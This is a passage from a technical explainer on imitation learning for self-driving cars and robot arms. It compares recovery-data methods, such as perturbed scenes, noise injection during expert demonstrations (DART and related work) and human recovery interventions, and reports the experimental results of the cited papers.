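Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. Their well-known figure of about 98% was measured differently, as the share of time the real car steered itself on a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, excluding lane changes and turns from one road onto another. If each takeover on that drive had also lasted six seconds, 98% would mean 12 takeovers per hour. The car also drove 10 miles of a multi-lane highway without a takeover.

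The paper has no ablation comparing its network with the same network trained without the shifted and rotated images. Its results show that the whole method was good enough for lane following on those roads, but not how much the augmentation contributed. The simulator can't show this either, because it produces its images with the same transformation as the training data. A network that relied on distortions from that transformation, such as leaning lamp posts, could do well in the simulator, and only the road test would reveal this.

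### Perturbing a drawn scene

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving car company Waymo, avoided distorted images by giving the policy a drawing of the scene from above instead of camera images. Separate software detects the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the computer draws them along with the lanes, traffic lights, planned route and the car's own past positions. The policy uses this drawing to predict where the car should be over the next two seconds, and a controller turns these positions into steering and acceleration. Displacing the car only requires drawing the scene from a different position.

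Plain cloning was not enough even with about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. On narrow streets the clone got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. Bansal and colleagues therefore added perturbed examples:

1. Take a recorded stretch of driving, and keep its start and end fixed.
2. Move the point in the middle by up to 0.5 metres along and across the road, and turn the car there by up to 60 degrees either way. All values in these ranges are equally likely.
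3. Fit a smooth path through the start, the moved point and the end. Discard paths that bend too sharply to be practical.
4. Add the result to the training data with a tenth of the weight of a real example, so that the policy does not pick up a habit of swerving.

Some of these paths run into another vehicle or leave the road. The researchers kept them on purpose, since the recordings contained no real collisions from which to learn. But a policy that merely copied such a path would learn to crash, so they added losses that penalise the outcome whatever the path in the data does. For each future step k, the policy outputs a map Bₖ(x, y) of how likely the car is to cover each pixel. The collision loss at that step is

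(1/WH) Σ Bₖ(x, y) · Oₖ(x, y), summed over all pixels,

where the image is W pixels wide and H high, and Oₖ is 1 where another road user was at that moment and 0 elsewhere. The loss for leaving the road has the same form, with a 1 for every pixel off the road. Another loss penalises any part of the car's predicted position that lies outside the target path, regardless of speed.

On ordinary recordings, the collision loss soon stops having any effect because the policy learns to predict positions close to the recorded ones, and these never overlap with anything. The perturbed examples keep the loss useful throughout training, but on them the imitation loss still pulls the policy towards the bad path. Bansal and colleagues tried weakening the imitation loss by either halving its weight or switching it off for a random half of the examples, which they call imitation dropout.

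They compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Starting off course before a bend | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never recovers | Collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck |
| Plus perturbed paths | Recovers at lower speeds, less reliably at higher ones | Collides about half the time |
| Plus added losses | Recovers at lower speeds, less reliably at higher ones | Collides about half the time |
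| Added losses, imitation at half weight | Always recovers | Collides about half the time |
| Added losses, imitation dropout | Always recovers | Collides in 10% of cases |

The perturbed paths produced the first large gain in recovery, from no successes to at least half. The added losses made little visible difference until the imitation loss had less weight. A 10% collision rate over 20 variations is two collisions, and Bansal and colleagues point out that in the hardest variations the car may not have had time to steer around the obstacle. All five versions handled plain lane following, stop signs and red lights. The version with imitation dropout did worse behind a slow car than the version that halved the imitation loss's weight. It tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road in the two most extreme cases.

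Again, the model with the lower held-out error was the worse driver. The imitation-only version predicted the expert's undisturbed driving more accurately than the version with imitation dropout, but it drove far worse. On perturbed test examples, the imitation-only version had larger errors than the same model trained with perturbations.

The version with imitation dropout also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, although its developers judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Drawing the scene removes image artefacts but makes the policy depend on the perception software. The other vehicles in a perturbed example still follow their recorded paths, so they do not react when the displaced car moves towards them.

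### Leaving the way back to a controller

A simulator can supply true camera images from displaced positions. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, did this in CARLA, in a way that avoids calculating a return path:

1. While an expert program drives, attach a second camera to the car. At every time step, shift it by up to 1 metre to the left or right and rotate it by up to 5 degrees, both uniformly at random.
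2. Record the expert's future positions, called waypoints, and convert them into the coordinates of the displaced camera.
3. During training, use the displaced view instead of the normal one half the time.

The waypoints still lie in the middle of the lane, where the expert drove, and do not describe how a displaced car would get there. A simple feedback controller beneath the policy brings the car back by steering towards a waypoint a few metres ahead. For example, if the car is 1 metre too far right, a waypoint 3 metres ahead appears about 18 degrees to the left, and the controller steers left to reduce that angle.

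Unlike NVIDIA's recipe, this method requires the policy to learn only where the lane is, while the controller determines how quickly the car returns. An engineer can adjust the return without retraining the policy, but a controller that overshoots will spoil the recovery even if every prediction is correct. The method also can't be applied directly to a policy that outputs steering angles, because the expert's original steering angle would keep a displaced car off course.

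Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect of adding only the displaced views. The driving score again combines route completion with a penalty for infractions. Each figure is an average over three trained models, and each cell gives the result without displaced views, then the result with them.

| Test routes | Route information | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
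|---|---|---|---|---|
| New towns | Commands such as "turn right" | 32 → 35 | 56% → 54% | Not given |
| New towns | Points in the lane | 43 → 49 | 93% → 90% | 0.55 → 0.10 |
| Training towns | Points in the lane | 57 → 66 | 90% → 94% | 0.19 → 0.07 |

The driving scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points, so the gains in the new towns could partly be chance. The drop in collisions with fixed objects is more convincing. In CARLA, these objects stand only outside the lanes, so hitting fewer of them means leaving the lane less often.

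According to Jaeger and colleagues, the range of errors that the network learns to correct equals the range of the perturbations. A car outside that range, for example 2 metres off its line or pointing 15 degrees the wrong way, is again in a state missing from the data. The perturbations should therefore cover the offsets that occur in rollouts.

### Recovery that comes from the route

In the first row of the table, displaced views did not increase the share of the route completed by models that received only commands. Most leading CARLA models of the time had never trained on displaced views, yet they finished most of their routes. Jaeger and colleagues traced this to an input called target points, which are positions in the lane centre, about 30 metres apart, that mark the route. In a model trained without displaced views, replacing target points with commands cut route completion from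 84% to 56%.

When the researchers forced a car out of its lane, models with target points steered toward the nearest one. Since the points lie in the middle of the lane, this corrected the accumulated drift at every point. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, steering toward it made the car cut the corner and drive into the opposing lane. Steering toward target points also requires accurate maps and positioning, which are available in CARLA but may not be on a real road.

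The route input also makes a more recent result hard to interpret. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, deliberately left out synthetic recovery data. The policy receives camera images, laser scans, the car's motion and 25 points along the lane ahead. It learned from 3.3 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot in two towns. In Kieto's own runs, it drove for hours on otherwise empty roads without a collision. It sometimes left the lane or even the road, then steered back and continued on its route. Kieto observed these recoveries but did not measure how often they succeeded.

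Two features of the experiment could explain them. Each of the 448 recordings starts with the car up to 25 centimetres to one side and up to 3 degrees off its heading, so each one can begin with a small correction by the autopilot. The lane points also come from the simulator's own map and the car's exact position. When the car is 2 metres off, they show it directly, however unfamiliar the camera image is. Kieto presents the link between small corrections and large recoveries as a hypothesis, and proposes a way to test it:

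1. Start the car 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, with its heading correct or turned by 15 or 30 degrees.
2. Count a recovery if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car comes within 0.5 metres of the centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and stays there for a second.
3. Plot the recovery rate against the offset, and compare policies trained with no displaced starts, with small ones, and with explicit recovery data.

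Removing the lane points, or adding errors to them, would show how much of the recovery depends on the map.

### Pushing the car in a reconstructed scene

Jaeger and colleagues suggested that software that synthesises new camera views could replace the simulator when the data come from real roads. Simulators such as HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey now do something similar by reconstructing scenes from real driving recordings and rendering the camera image from wherever the car goes. This removes the need to treat the world as flat.

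*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on 269 junction turns from these three simulators, and the models passed only 36% of the turns on average. Small errors in direction were often enough to cause a failure. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. Each model was vulnerable to rotation in only one direction, which differed between models.

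Recovery data looks like the obvious remedy for such errors. Gao and colleagues tried it on a policy of their own, which they had built from the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system:

1. Run the policy in AlpaSim scenes set aside for training, and push the car off its line before and inside junctions. Inside a junction the pushes went up to 2 degrees and 0.875 metres.
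2. Save the states from the 1.5 seconds after each push, 9,091 in all. A program with access to the map labels each one with a path back to the lane.
3. Continue training for 12,000 steps, and draw a quarter of every batch from these states.
4. As a control, continue training from the same starting point for as many steps without the new data.

| Test | Control | With recovery data | Paired difference, with 95% interval |
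|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim turns with an added push | 14 of 27 | 23 of 27 | Not given |
| Odyssey turns, no push | 60.2% | 57.7% | −6.3 points (−16.1 to +3.7) |
| HUGSIM turns, no push | 52.0% | 34.2% | −16.8 points (−27.3 to −6.3) |

The paired differences include only turns scored for both policies, so they don't exactly match the gap between the two percentages. The policy that had learned to undo the pushes did not differ reliably from the other policy on AlpaSim turns without a push, and its ordinary turns on HUGSIM were clearly worse. This result comes from a single training run.

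The route again partly explains this. It followed the lane accurately during data collection, so the policy could learn to correct its position by steering towards the route. When Gao and colleagues moved the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the policy's planned path moved by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. Odyssey supplies a less accurate route, which lay outside the lane at 7 of the 12 corners they examined. The policy trained on recovery data completed only 2 of 12 Odyssey turns without incident, all of which the original policy had driven cleanly, but it completed 11 when given an accurate route.

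They then made the route unreliable during data collection. In two thirds of the episodes, they displaced it by up to 3 metres while the labels still led back to the true lane. They also used larger pushes, of 2 to 15 degrees or 0.5 to 2 metres. The resulting policy followed a displaced route no more than the control did, and it still handled 21 of the 27 pushes. It completed 6 of the 12 Odyssey turns without incident.

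These experiments do not show how much recovery data would help a plain behavior-cloned policy. The original policy had already trained on states from its own rollouts, and about a tenth of its training samples were displaced views of recorded drives, so the new data could add only what these had left out. The pushes also move the car suddenly, so they may miss states that a policy reaches by drifting gradually.

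Two variants with unreliable routes, each trained from three different starting policies, passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the policies they started from. But the control also improved, just from longer training. Some variants still appeared better on Odyssey than a control trained for half as many steps. No variant was reliably better on any of the three benchmarks than a control trained for equally many steps, though the researchers trained that control from only one of the three starting policies.

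## Disturbing the expert during data collection

A formula or a program with a map can label off-course images. An expert who is already at the controls can label them too, provided that something pushes the car off course. In noise injection, a computer supplies the push by adding a disturbance to the expert's actions:

1. The expert observes the current state and chooses an action.
2. The computer draws a disturbance, adds it to the action and executes the sum.
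3. The computer stores the observation with the action the expert chose, without the disturbance. This is the clean label.
4. The expert sees where the disturbed action has led and responds, and the cycle starts again.

The state moves from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ + wₜ), where uₜ is the expert's action and wₜ is the disturbance, but the recording contains only xₜ and uₜ. Training is then ordinary behaviour cloning. Unlike in DAgger, the clone never controls the machine during data collection.

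### Why the label must be clean

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller et al., 2017) shows a typical disturbance from the recordings. For about a second, the computer pushes the steering to the right and the car drifts. The driver then steers left, and about a second and a half later the car is back on course. The car receives the sum of the driver's steering and the disturbance, but only the driver's steering goes into the training data.

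A policy trained on the executed steering, which is the sum of the expert's steering and the disturbance, would learn to leave the lane. During the first second, the camera shows a car near the middle of its lane while the executed steering points right.

How much damage it does to train a clone on the executed actions instead of the intended ones depends on how the disturbance varies over time. If each step gets a fresh disturbance that averages zero, pushes to the left and right are equally likely in any given state. The clone would still approach the intended action on average, but it would need more data because the labels are noisier. A disturbance that lasts over many steps is worse. A car to the right of centre is often there because something is still pushing it right, so the average executed action in that state points too far right, and more data doesn't correct it.

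Noisy labels can ruin a clone even when the noise is drawn afresh at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six action values between −1 and 1. Their largest disturbance changed each value by about 0.4. Clones trained on the noisy labels failed badly, while those trained on the clean labels improved.

### Twelve noisy minutes in two hours

Lasting disturbances suit driving because brief ones largely cancel out. A car's change of heading depends roughly on the sum of its steering disturbances. Ten independent disturbances of typical size s, one per frame, typically add up to about √10 (3.2) times s, while a constant push of size s over ten frames adds up to 10 times s. Codevilla and colleagues therefore used triangular pulses, which rise and fall gradually, to imitate a slow drift.

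Their policy drives in CARLA from camera images and commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". A person drove for two hours in one town, with noise injected for about 12 minutes of that time. The cars also had side cameras, as in NVIDIA's setup, but the researchers had found that side cameras alone did not make the policy robust enough.

They then tested each version on 50 trips in the training town and 50 in a new one. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time.

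| Version | Success, training town | Success, new town | Km per infraction, training town | Km per infraction, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, with a separate output branch for each command | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |
| Command as an ordinary input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Full model without noisy driving data | 56% | 22% | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| Full model without image augmentation | 80% | 0% | 4.03 | 0.36 |
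| Full model with a shallower network | 46% | 14% | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Direction to the goal instead of commands | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| No commands | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |

Without the noisy data, the car completed 28 trips instead of 44 in the training town and 11 instead of 32 in the new one. It also committed infractions about twice as often per kilometre. The paper does not specify whether ordinary driving replaced the missing 12 minutes, but losing a tenth of the data would hardly explain such a large drop.

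The noisy data did not make up for other weaknesses. The model trained without image augmentation (random changes to contrast, brightness and blur) never reached a goal in the new town. Distance per infraction can also be misleading, because the model without commands committed few infractions in the training town by taking whichever road was easiest.

The effect was similar on a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area with 14 intersections. On average over three runs, leaving out the noisy data raised human interventions from 0.67 to 8.67 per run and missed turns from none to 24.4%, and doubled the time to complete the course. The driver's signals passed through the onboard computer, which made noise injection possible and gave the training data a delay similar to the one the clone would face.

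Codevilla and colleagues report that driving under strong noise was quite exhausting, but a small amount of noise was enough to stabilise the policy.

### Fitting the noise to the clone's errors

The pulses imitate drift in general. DART (Laskey et al.) instead trains a first clone, measures its errors, and disturbs the expert by a similar amount in the same directions.

The method starts from a bound on the shift, the difference between the clone's loss on the expert's runs and on its own. Let p_clone be the probability distribution of the clone's runs and p_noisy that of the disturbed expert's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p_clone ‖ p_noisy), is zero when the two agree and grows as the clone's runs become less likely under the disturbed expert. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, then

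|E[J on the noisy expert's runs] − E[J on the clone's runs]| ≤ T √(½ KL(p_clone ‖ p_noisy)).

The proof combines two bounds. Because J lies between 0 and T, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most T times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2).

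Both distributions share the same starting states and the same physics, so these cancel out of the divergence. To reduce it, DART chooses the noise under which the expert would be most likely to take the clone's actions. For Gaussian noise, the best covariance matrix is the average of the clone's errors multiplied by themselves:

Σ̂ = average of (π̂(x) − π*(x))(π̂(x) − π*(x))ᵀ,

where π̂ is the clone and π* the expert. The diagonal entries give the average squared error in each action value. The other entries show which errors tend to occur together.

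Ideally, this average would cover the states that the final clone visits, but these are unknown until the data is complete. DART therefore uses the disturbed expert's states and updates the noise in rounds:

1. Choose an initial noise level and a target α, which is a guess at the final clone's total squared error over a run of T steps.
2. Record N demonstrations with the current noise, keeping the clean labels.
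3. Train a clone on all demonstrations so far.
4. Compare the clone's actions with the expert's, preferably on demonstrations held out from its training, and compute Σ̂.
5. Set the new noise covariance to Σ = α · Σ̂ / (T · tr Σ̂), where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.
6. Repeat from step 2 for K rounds in total, then train the final clone on everything.

Step 5 keeps the shape of the errors but changes their overall size. Suppose a robot has two action values, for forward and sideways movement, and its first clone gives Σ̂ = diag(0.04, 0.01). Its typical errors are then 0.2 forward and 0.1 sideways. The trace is 0.05, so the total squared error over 100 steps is 5. If the designer expects the final clone's total error to be three times as large on its own runs, α is 15 and the new covariance is diag(0.12, 0.03). The typical push grows by only 73%, to about 0.35 forward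 and 0.17 sideways, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

When the expert chooses among a few discrete actions, the computer sometimes replaces the chosen action with a different one picked at random. The best replacement rate is the rate at which the clone disagrees with the expert.

Gaussian noise of this kind does not capture whether a clone's errors consistently go in one direction. A clone that always steers 0.2 too far right produces the same entry of 0.04 as one whose errors scatter evenly to both sides with a standard deviation of 0.2. DART would disturb the expert the same way in both cases, with a new random push to either side at every step. The first clone drifts much further than these pushes would carry it, which again favours longer pulses for driving.

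### How little the divergence bound proves

Laskey and colleagues also offer a proposition to explain why noise helps. They state that if the expert is deterministic and the clone makes any errors, Gaussian noise always makes KL(p_clone ‖ p_noisy) smaller than the same divergence without noise. Without noise, the divergence is infinite because the clone takes actions that the expert would never take. They argue that noise makes it finite by giving every action some probability.

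For continuous actions, the claimed improvement requires a clone whose actions are random. A deterministic clone puts all its probability on one exact action, and a Gaussian distribution gives any exact action a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite with or without noise. If the clone is random, its divergence from a noise-free expert is infinite even when its average action is right, so the divergence doesn't measure the clone's errors. The noise must also cover every direction in which the clone's actions vary, and the clone's expected squared error relative to the noise must be finite.

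Even when these conditions hold, "finite" may still be enormous. Suppose the clone's average action is off by 0.2 at every step, and both the clone and the expert have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each step then adds 0.2²/(2σ²) to the divergence:

| σ | Divergence per step | Over 100 steps | Bound on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 20,000 | 100T |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 5T |
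| 1 | 0.02 | 2 | T |

The loss over a run never exceeds T, so none of these bounds is informative, not even the one where the noise matches the error. The proposition also holds for every noise level in the table, so it can't be used to choose one. The bound gives DART a sensible quantity to optimise, but the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### DART in simulation and on a robot

Laskey and colleagues found that DART matched DAgger in their four simulated locomotion tasks. On Walker and Humanoid, plain cloning fell short, as did a version of DAgger that retrained less often to save computing time. On Humanoid, which has 17 action values, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the clone less often. The noise lowered the expert's reward during collection by only 5%, whereas the partly trained policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the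 expert.

They then tested the method with people. A Toyota robot had to use its camera images to push aside boxes and bottles in a cupboard and clear a path to a mustard bottle. Four supervisors with experience in robotics but not imitation learning each recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more with each of three methods, in varying order. DART updated its noise once, after the first 10 demonstrations, and scaled the measured covariance by either 3 or 6.

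| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 49% |
| DART, covariance scaled by 3 | 79% |
| DART, covariance scaled by 6 | 72% |

Each evaluation used 20 different starting arrangements, and the person judging success did not know which method was running. The gain over plain cloning is large. The difference between the two noise levels is small for a study with four supervisors, but Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for people to handle.

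### When the expert has several good choices

DART treats every difference between clone and expert as an error to simulate. This goes wrong when the expert has more than one good option. If a person sweeping a table goes left half the time and right half the time, at speeds of −1 and +1, a clone that predicts a single action learns the average, a speed of 0. Its squared error is 1 at every step, so DART would add noise as large as the movement.

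*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh et al., 2021) replaces the single prediction with a mixture of up to five. It estimates the mixture and the noise level together, so the noise reflects errors around each prediction rather than the distance between them. In simulation, the noise stayed small with the mixture but became excessive with a single-action policy.

They also trained a robot arm to sweep two objects off a table. A person gave ten demonstrations over five rounds, starting with either object, and each policy had 100 trials:

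| Policy | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | 7% | 18% |
| Several possible actions | 51% | 91% |

Noise therefore helped much more once the policy could represent the person's choices.

*Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) presents a later variant for demonstrations of uneven quality. It gives more weight to demonstrations that achieve the task well when fitting both the policy and the noise. In a simulated digging task, ordinary DART learned to dig stably but too shallowly, because some of the demonstrations were too shallow. With weighting but no noise, the digger drifted to the wrong position, which is the problem noise injection is meant to correct.

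### Fixed noise, with some runs left clean

Zhang and colleagues simplify the procedure further. They never train an intermediate clone or fit a covariance:

1. Choose a noise size σ and the share of demonstrations to leave clean, for example half.
2. Record the clean demonstrations as usual.
3. Record the others while adding a disturbance at every step. Its direction is random and all directions are equally likely, which makes the noise isotropic. Its length is at most σ.
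4. Store the clean labels in both cases and train one clone on all the data.

Their Theorem 2 applies if the system is closed-loop stable under the expert, and if the system, the expert and the clone all respond smoothly. For an equal mix of clean and noisy runs, and σ below a limit set by that smoothness,

J_traj ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × J_demo,

where J_demo is the clone's squared error on the mixture. The constant depends on the stability and smoothness of the system but not on T. The system may be open-loop unstable, a case in which no learning method can rule out exponential error growth from clean demonstrations alone. The expert also doesn't need to see the clone's mistakes.

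A more detailed version of the bound suggests that the factor T often matters little. Its first term is proportional to the error on clean runs and does not depend on T. Its second term counts how often the clone's error exceeds a threshold set by σ, and is on the order of (T/σ⁴) × J_demo² if large errors are rare enough. With T = 300, σ = 0.5 and an error of 0.0001 on both kinds of run, and ignoring constants, Theorem 2 gives 0.12, whereas the detailed version gives about 0.00015. A good fit therefore reduces the clean error and also makes the second term negligible.

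### Which errors the noise explores

Equal noise on every action spreads the states unequally. If we repeat the expert's run many times with small random pushes on the actions, the states at any given step form a cloud around the expert's path. The controllability Gramian is a matrix that describes the shape of this cloud for pushes of standard size. It adds up the effects of all earlier pushes, after allowing for the expert's corrections since then. The cloud is wide in directions where the effects last or grow, and narrow where the expert quickly removes them or where the actions have little influence.

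Suppose the expert's corrections multiply a deviation by 0.9 per step in one direction and by 0.5 in another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. After many steps, the standard deviation of the state is 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.23 in the first direction and 0.1/√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.12 in the second. The standard deviation is zero in a direction that the actions cannot affect.

Like noise added to the expert's actions, a clone's errors reach the state through actions, so they build up mostly in the directions the noise disturbs. Noise therefore supplies the most recovery examples where the clone is likely to drift most. Earlier guarantees needed data in every direction, including those the actions can hardly affect, but Zhang and colleagues show that a smooth policy can do without such full coverage. In a nonlinear system, some of the error spreads into other directions, but this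 part shrinks with the square of the deviation, so it is minor while the clone stays close to the expert's path.

### Why noisy runs alone can mislead

The clean runs in the mixture matter because noise keeps the expert away from its best path. Zhang and colleagues show this with a system whose state changes by the chosen action, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ. The expert chooses uₜ = −xₜ, which takes the state to zero in one step and keeps it there.

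With an added disturbance of fixed length σ, every state recorded after the first step lies exactly σ from zero. A clone can copy the expert perfectly in all these states and still choose a wrong action at zero, where it will spend nearly all its time without the noise. If M limits how fast the policy's slope can change, the error at zero can be on the order of Mσ², and the trajectory error on the order of M²σ⁴. Adding more noisy runs doesn't reduce these errors, but a single clean run records the right action at zero. For other common kinds of noise, Zhang and colleagues state a similar result that holds with high probability when there are many action dimensions.

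Including clean runs also changes how large the noise should be. When all runs are noisy, Zhang and colleagues' bound contains both J_demo/σ² and a penalty proportional to σ². The bound is smallest when σ² is proportional to the square root of J_demo, so the noise should shrink as the clone improves. When the data also includes clean runs, the penalty disappears, and larger noise is better up to the smoothness limit.

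In Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, larger noise improved the clone, and the best results roughly matched those of DAgger and DART, which each used five rounds of collection and retraining. On Humanoid, fixed noise performed more reliably than either. They attribute this to DAgger's poor early policies and DART's aggressive shaping of the noise, but their Humanoid plot has no error bars. In a separate HalfCheetah test, they varied the share of data collected without noise from none to all. Once there were enough noisy runs, the share made little difference, so the flaw in purely noisy data may be small in practice.

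### Two verdicts on isotropic noise

Laskey and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about isotropic noise. It performed poorly in their locomotion tests and led to unsafe policies, which they took as evidence for optimising the noise. Much of the disagreement comes from how large the noise was. Their isotropic baseline used the identity matrix as its covariance, so the noise in every action value had a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average squared length of the disturbance at each step, assuming both simulators scale actions alike.

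| Task | Laskey and colleagues, isotropic | Laskey and colleagues, random shape that matched DART | Zhang and colleagues, isotropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, 6 action values | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Humanoid, 17 action values | 17 | 0.5 | 0.0025 to 0.0625 |

On Humanoid, the failed baseline was at least 272 times as large as the noise Zhang and colleagues used, measured by squared length.

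The middle column comes from an additional experiment in which Laskey and colleagues drew random covariance matrices, unrelated to the clone's errors, and scaled them to different sizes. Noise scaled to 0.5 worked about as well as DART, but noise scaled to 0.005, 5 or 10 could lead to far higher losses. The size of the noise therefore mattered much more than its shape. DART's practical advantage was estimating a suitable size from the clone's errors, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried several sizes.

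The two studies also mixed clean and disturbed demonstrations differently. Laskey and colleagues' isotropic baseline started with one ordinary demonstration and disturbed the rest, up to 200 in total, whereas Zhang and colleagues left half their runs clean. The share of clean runs mattered little on HalfCheetah, so this difference probably explains less than the size of the disturbance does. The experts, simulator versions and amounts of data also differed.

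Some disagreement remains on Humanoid, where the noise size that matched DART is eight times the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried. Neither paper directly compares identity covariance with smaller isotropic noise. For a new task, it is reasonable to start with moderate isotropic noise and fit its shape only if one action is much more sensitive than the others.

### Choosing the size and timing

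The results suggest a procedure for setting the noise:

1. Record ordinary demonstrations, train a first clone, and measure its typical error in each action value on held-out data. Noise of about this size is a natural starting point.
2. Increase the noise in small steps while the expert can still complete the task. For Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set their upper limit where the expert's falls reduced the recorded steps to about 80% of the maximum.
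3. Check that the noisy recordings cover the offsets that occur in the clone's rollouts.
4. Keep a substantial share of clean runs. Half is the share in Theorem 2, but Codevilla and colleagues needed noise in only a tenth of their data.
5. Retrain, and repeat the perturbation test with pushes in several directions.

The timing of disturbances depends on how quickly the system responds. Fresh noise at every step worked for simulated running robots, but a car needs longer pulses. Until the driver reacts, a steering disturbance of curvature κ moves the car sideways by about κs²/2 over a distance of s metres. At 15 metres per second, a curvature of 0.002 per metre gives an offset of about 0.2 metres after one second and 0.9 metres after two. Doubling the pulse length therefore quadruples the offset. Pauses between pulses give the driver time to return fully to the lane, so the recordings contain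 complete recoveries.

### Where noise injection fails

Adding noise yields examples of recovery only when the expert is able to recover. If a small push makes a robot drop a part or break a glass, more noise mostly produces more failures. Zhang and colleagues accept that isotropic noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Noise is also risky for a car on a public road, where a push that is harmless in an empty lane may be dangerous beside a lorry. Codevilla and colleagues injected their noise in a simulator and on a small truck.

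The guarantee also fails for an expert whose actions change abruptly between nearby positions. A planning program may steer left around an obstacle from one position and right from a position a centimetre away. Noise moves the expert back and forth across this boundary, and a smooth clone averages the two choices and heads for the obstacle. A policy that can represent several possible actions may help in practice, but Theorem 2 doesn't cover it. Noise also makes long action chunks harder to learn, because the expert's later actions respond to disturbances that the clone could not have predicted.

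A human expert's labels may be poor even when they exclude the injected noise. In Codevilla and colleagues' example, the driver began to correct only after the car had drifted for about a second. Until then, the recording pairs slightly off-course images with nearly straight steering, which could teach a clone to ignore small errors. People may also grip the controls harder, slow down or overcorrect when they expect a push. Laskey and colleagues note that their analysis assumes the noise does not affect the expert, which may not be true of people. One can check for an effect by comparing the same person's actions in similar states with and without noise. If the actions differ clearly, weaker noise and shorter sessions are safer than more data of the same kind.

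## Demonstrating recovery in robot manipulation

A cloned policy can learn from small pushes during data collection how to steer a robot arm back to its path, but not what to do after dropping a cup, closing the gripper on nothing or jamming a lid at an angle. After a missed grasp, for example, the gripper has to open, rise and try again. An expert who never misses won't demonstrate that sequence, even with a little noise added to each action.

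These recoveries also undo progress. A robot that has jammed a lid must first lift it off, whereas a driver can correct a drift while still moving along the road. The cause may also occur well before the visible failure. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early planning error can stay hidden until the robot handles an object later in the task. For example, a hanger held slightly too low causes no trouble until the robot tries to push it into a collar.

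Ordinary recordings contain few such recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes.

### Recording a recovery in advance

The cheapest way to get more recoveries is to stage the failures:

1. List the failures that matter, from a few rollouts of a first clone or, if there is no clone yet, from experience with the task.
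2. Put the scene into one of these states. For example, lay the cup on its side, wedge the lid, or close the gripper beside the object.
3. Start recording, and bring the robot back to a state that ordinary demonstrations cover, such as an open gripper above the object.
4. Complete the step that failed, then stop.
5. Vary the position and severity of the failure, and add the recordings to the ordinary demonstrations.

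If a recording also includes the failure itself, the actions that caused it must not become training targets. The loss on such a recording is

Σₜ mₜ ‖π̂(xₜ) − uₜ‖²,

where mₜ is 0 up to the failure and 1 afterwards. Without this mask, a recording of someone missing a cup and then recovering also trains the clone to miss the cup.

Some other training methods can use the failures. Hu and colleagues cite a protocol by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2023) in which operators deliberately fail, back up and then succeed. The protocol is meant for offline reinforcement learning, which uses the failures to estimate how promising each state is. Behaviour cloning makes no such estimate and copies whatever actions it is given.

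The weakness of staging is that a person has to guess how the clone will fail. Hu and colleagues argue that contrived failures may not resemble the clone's real ones, but they don't compare staged recoveries with their own method.

### Recoveries from the clone's own failures

In RaC, Hu and colleagues first train a clone on ordinary demonstrations. A person then watches it run and, when it seems about to fail, takes over with a virtual-reality controller to demonstrate a recovery.

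A person can respond to a robot's mistake with a recovery, which brings the robot to a state from earlier in the demonstrated task, or a correction, which brings it to a state from later in the task. If a hanger misses the collar of a shirt, pulling it back out is a recovery and pushing it into the collar is a correction.

Two rules govern each intervention:

1. **Recover, then correct.** The person first returns the robot to a familiar state and then completes the current step.
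2. **Stop after the intervention.** The episode ends there, even if the task has further steps.

To help the person follow the first rule, the camera display shows a heatmap of where the grippers were during the original demonstrations. The second rule excludes later steps that would start from states the person and the clone produced together, which the clone might not reach alone. It also leaves more of the budget for the early steps, which the later ones depend on.

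Training uses only the person's actions from these episodes, which excludes the clone's actions that led to the failure. If the clone completes the task without help, its actions also go into the training data. Hu and colleagues then retrain the policy on everything collected so far and begin another round.

Recovery is probably easier to learn than the step itself. For example, a robot putting a hanger through a shirt collar has only one opening to aim for, but it can pull the hanger back to many acceptable places. A cloned policy that is mediocre at the insertion can therefore still succeed by trying again.

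Suppose that an attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and that after a failed attempt the robot gets back to a familiar state with probability r. With unlimited retries, the chance of completing the step is

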